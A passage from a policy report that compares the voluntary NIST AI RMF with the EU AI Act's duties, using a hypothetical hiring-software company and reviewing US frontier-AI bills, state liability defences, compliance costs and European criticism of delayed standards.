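- Could one document satisfy an assessor who asked about either item?
- Does meeting one item always mean meeting the other?

Items that pass the first test merge into a common control. If one item is stricter, the control uses the stricter requirement. If each demands something that the other does not, the control includes both demands. This reduces the 154 items to 12 controls, and a company needs 20 documents instead of 37 to show that it meets them, a saving of 46 per cent. The saving would be 39 per cent if the starting number of documents were 33, and 51 per cent if it were 41. These figures come from imaginary transport projects designed for the study, so they would not necessarily hold for a real company or for hiring software.

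The study also reports that the 12 controls cover 92 per cent of the Act, meaning that they address 34 of the 37 items taken from it. This figure does not measure the Act's overlap with the AI RMF. The count excludes eight of roughly 45 duties because they concern assessment bodies, market surveillance or CE marking. Including them would lower coverage to about 76 per cent.

No one has tested whether a second team would make the same matches as the study. One reason to doubt it is that the study pairs the Act's rules on data quality with Measure 2.6, which is about safety. Dhiman's mapping is also untested, though it does not express the overlap as a percentage.

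A percentage would not help the hiring-software company much anyway, because the Act requires full compliance. Once the high-risk duties apply, a company cannot lawfully put its software on the EU market without a conformity assessment, even if it has 70 per cent of the paperwork.

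## Should the United States make the framework mandatory? How each side uses the European example

A legislature can make the AI RMF mandatory in a weaker or stronger sense by telling federal agencies to use it, giving companies a legal advantage for using it, or requiring companies to use it. Members of Congress have proposed requiring agencies to use it, and Colorado and Texas have passed laws that offer companies a legal advantage. The main bills on advanced AI before Congress in December 2026 would impose duties on companies, but through new rules for the most powerful models rather than the AI RMF.

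### An order to federal agencies

In November 2023, Senators Jerry Moran and Mark Warner introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, which would have required federal agencies to apply the AI RMF to the AI they use. A House version followed in January 2024. Neither became law before that Congress ended a year later.

The bill would have affected the hiring-software company only as a supplier. An agency that wanted to use the software to shortlist its own applicants would have had to apply the framework, and would probably have asked the company for its test results. But the agency would have set its own risk tolerance, so it could have complied and still bought biased software.

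Federal agencies may end up using the framework even if it stays voluntary. According to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), NIST plans further guidance on using the AI RMF to carry out the AI instructions that agencies receive from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

### A defence for companies that use it

Under Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which covered hiring, a company could escape liability by proving that it had found and fixed its violation through feedback, testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework. For this affirmative defence, the law accepted the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework. Lawmakers later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and went back to rewriting it, so the 2024 wording may no longer be current.

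Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or with another recognised framework. The hiring-software company might rarely need this defence, because Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a gap between men's and women's selection rates does not prove intent by itself.

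These defences resemble the EU's presumption of conformity, since both reward a company for following a voluntary document. But the EU's presumption puts the burden of proof on the authority, whereas in Texas the company has to prove its defence. The NIST profile is also much vaguer than a harmonised standard. NIST lets organisations choose which of the profile's suggestions to follow, so a court would have to decide what it means to comply "substantially" with it.

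Another difficulty is that when a state law refers to the "latest version" of NIST's guidance, NIST can change the conditions for a defence under that law by rewriting the guidance, without a vote in the state legislature. The White House has ordered NIST to rewrite the AI RMF.

### Duties for frontier developers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

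| Proposal | Main control | Who evaluates the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government safety standards, with power to block a release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

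The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made the Department of Energy responsible for compulsory testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

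The original July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a law might treat the AI RMF. It requires a large developer to publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". These could include the AI RMF, but the provision does not name it. The developer must also set risk thresholds, assess its models against them and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows its framework.

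For the largest developers, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether the precautions are adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by events such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. The AI RMF leaves this judgement to the company.

The hiring-software company would fall far outside the July bill's scope. To count as a large developer, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, had revenue above $50 million, and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The closest European equivalent is therefore the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the costs or benefits of the EU's rules on hiring software are weak evidence for or against these bills.

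The July bill, H.R. 9925, was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, if passed, would change NIST's role more than the AI RMF did. Under it, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight.

### What the federal government does now

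A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result licensing in practice. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

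Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make this approach official. They also report that the White House has set December 31 as the deadline for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. Whether a request is voluntary makes little difference to a company that can lose access to its market for declining it. Such a company would arguably be better off with a law that defined in advance what counted as a pass.

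In November 2026, by contrast, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which the OCC now calls "super intelligence". The framework's executive summary builds on the OCC's existing guidance on model risk and each bank's own risk management, and does not mention the AI RMF. The OCC also says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, whereas the AI RMF calls for a documented risk tolerance.

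The OCC's supervisory framework does not bind banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), written for the law firm's clients, points out that the framework shows what examiners may look for. A prudent bank will probably read it with that in mind.

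### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

On September 16, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies, and for mandatory independent audits (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). The signatories credit companies with some progress on transparency but argue that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. Schiff (2026) makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, citing social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves.

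The coalition does not mention the EU. It cites incidents involving AI agents that summer, as well as whistleblowers' accounts. This evidence supports rules on frontier models more strongly than a general duty to follow the AI RMF, since a developer could document its risk tolerances carefully and still lose control of a model.

The AI Act allows European authorities to overrule the hiring-software company, which NIST cannot do. But the high-risk duties do not apply to hiring until December 2027, so there is no record yet to strengthen the argument about enforcement. Nobody knows how often authorities will use this power, or whether the software will treat applicants more fairly as a result. It is therefore too early for Americans to cite those duties as a success or a failure.

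Companies that prefer voluntary guidance often value the control it leaves them. Schneider Electric argued, in a response to the White House's 2025 consultation on an AI Action Plan quoted in Schlenoff's slides, that letting AI developers and users assess their own risks gives them the flexibility to manage different uses. IBM wanted the government to use the AI RMF in "AI Diplomacy" to bring allies' policies closer to U.S. policy, which makes the framework an alternative to the European model as well as a tool for managers.

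NIST chose these quotations for a presentation about its own work, so they are flattering. They show that large companies find the framework useful and would like to keep it, but not that it prevents harm. A company that would otherwise face an inspector also has an interest in assessing itself. Salesforce came closer to the critics' concern when it complained that trust in AI "remains elusive" and supported giving businesses a way to demonstrate their efforts through an organisation like NIST.

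### One market or fifty rulebooks

Another argument for a mandate is that American exporters will have to satisfy the AI Act anyway. If the hiring-software company has already tested its data and built in human oversight for European customers, a matching American rule would add little to its costs. The rule would also stop the company from selling Americans a version with fewer safeguards.

This argument assumes that US requirements would match the EU's. If Congress required a different test for bias or different technical documentation, exporters would have to do the work twice. A company with no European customers would face the full cost of compliance for the first time, and it may well be smaller than the exporters.

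Some opponents of heavy regulation also want a federal law, because they don't want each state to have a different one. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state rules. The EU AI Act was also partly meant to prevent a patchwork of national laws, which complicates the case for treating the EU purely as a warning.

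The coalition behind the letter wants the opposite arrangement, with a federal minimum and states free to go further. Congress seems to be moving in that direction. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin presented the original FRONTIER Act, they wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December, none of the three main proposals would have overridden stronger state laws.

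### What compliance costs

Opponents of a mandate can point to an estimated cost of €23,850 to €40,400 per high-risk system. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes the estimate to the European Commission but names no document, so readers cannot check the assumptions behind it. The range covers only systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, so it does not apply to hiring software, which has no such product-safety regime to build on. Mills says that systems outside the range's coverage would cost more but does not say how much.

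The estimate is rough, but it implies a much heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. The upper figure is 0.002 per cent of annual turnover for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, about 0.4 per cent for one with €10 million, and 8 per cent for a start-up with €500,000. A firm with several systems would pay several times over, though some of the work, such as setting up a quality management system, should not need repeating. The estimate also excludes the benefits, including the value of a job to an applicant whom biased software would have rejected.

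A law that only required organizations to follow the AI RMF would probably cost less than the AI Act because it would leave out the formal steps. It would also achieve less, since much of the European system's expense comes from producing evidence that an outsider can check.

### Late standards and the critics in Europe

Europe's missed deadlines are better evidence for opponents of a mandatory framework. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, argues in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that postponing the high-risk duties left the Act's main faults in place: unfinished standards, scarce assessment bodies, and an unclear division of work between authorities. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing might still be waiting for it when the new deadline arrived. Raposo adds that uncertainty favours companies with the money and lawyers to handle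 it.

The situation has improved a little since she wrote in September, because the Commission has now listed EN 18286, but the standards for the AI system itself are still missing. She also doubts that one standard can serve fields as different as healthcare, law enforcement and education. That objection would apply at least as strongly to the AI RMF, which NIST wrote for every sector and use.

Another of Raposo's criticisms is less persuasive for the United States. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and she objects that only a few frontier developers can confidently tell whether they have exceeded that threshold. The July FRONTIER Act has the same kind of threshold, ten times higher. This uncertainty should not be a serious obstacle there, because the act was meant to cover only those few developers, and they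 know how much computation they used in training.

Other Europeans draw different lessons from the delay. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the amendments a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, says the Commission should have focused on guidance, resources, enforcement and timely standards. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, thinks people blame the standards too much, because companies can comply without them. Member states' enforcement bodies, by contrast, are legally necessary, and many were not ready.

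Caroli is right about the law, but the missing standards still helped to delay it, and an American legislature might well postpone a law for the same reason. The European experience is a reason to prepare the standards and the regulator before setting a date for the law to apply, but it is not a reason to avoid ever setting one.

### Why the AI RMF would make poor law

The most convincing objection to a direct mandate is that the framework's wording doesn't define an adequate evaluation. Suppose Congress turned Measure 2.11, on bias, into a legal duty. The hiring-software company could write a two-page memo recording the 70 per cent ratio, do nothing about it, and claim to have complied. If a court accepted the memo, the law would achieve little. If the court decided that an adequate evaluation needed a larger sample or a better ratio, the company would learn the rule only after breaking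 it.

Supporters of a mandate can fairly reply that the AI Act's duties are also broad, and that standards can supply the detail. EN 18286 shows that a committee can do this for quality management, but there is no such proof yet for accuracy, data or human oversight, where the technical questions are harder.

The technology also keeps changing. Schlenoff describes governance approaches designed for predictive AI as "brittle" now that autonomous agents carry out multistep tasks, and says that no consensus standards for agents exist yet. NIST can revise voluntary guidance without asking Congress, but if Congress copied version 1.0 into a statute, every correction would need another vote.

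### What copying the EU would require

Before making the framework mandatory, Congress would need text that an inspector could apply. A hypothetical rule for hiring software might read: "Before sale, the provider shall test the software on at least 1,000 applications. No group's selection rate shall fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate." Software that selected one group at 70 per cent of the highest group's rate would fail.

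Even this simple rule is unreliable when a group is small. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of the sample, only 20 of the 1,000 applications come from its members. Suppose the highest selection rate for any group is 30 per cent. If the software selects five of the 20, their rate is 25 per cent, which is 83 per cent of the highest rate, and the software passes. If it selects four, the ratio falls to 67 per cent and it fails, so one application decides whether the company may sell its product. A proper standard would need a minimum size for each group, a way to account for chance and perhaps an exception for job-related criteria, and people would disagree about all of them.

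Someone would also have to enforce the rule, and NIST has no inspectors. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission already enforces federal law on discrimination in hiring, so a new AI regulator's responsibilities would have to be clearly separated from the Commission's. Otherwise, the United States would reproduce the confusion over responsibilities that Raposo criticises in Europe.

If the United States copied the EU's rules, hiring software would not need an outside inspection. For systems that do need one, Congress would have to arrange for assessment bodies with enough skilled staff. The July FRONTIER Act has a procedure for licensing these bodies. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce decides whether they are adequate and whether the applicant is independent of the AI industry.

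This could be quicker than waiting for a standards committee, but verifiers might use different tests, and developers would have an incentive to hire the more lenient ones. As a safeguard, under the bill a verifier can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate protection, though for a catastrophic risk that penalty might come too late.

Finally, Congress would have to allow enough time. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write both the minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and the licensing rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI. In Europe, almost three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for standards and the listing of EN 18286. A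 rule for a few frontier developers should be quicker to write than standards for every high-risk use, but 180 days still looks optimistic.
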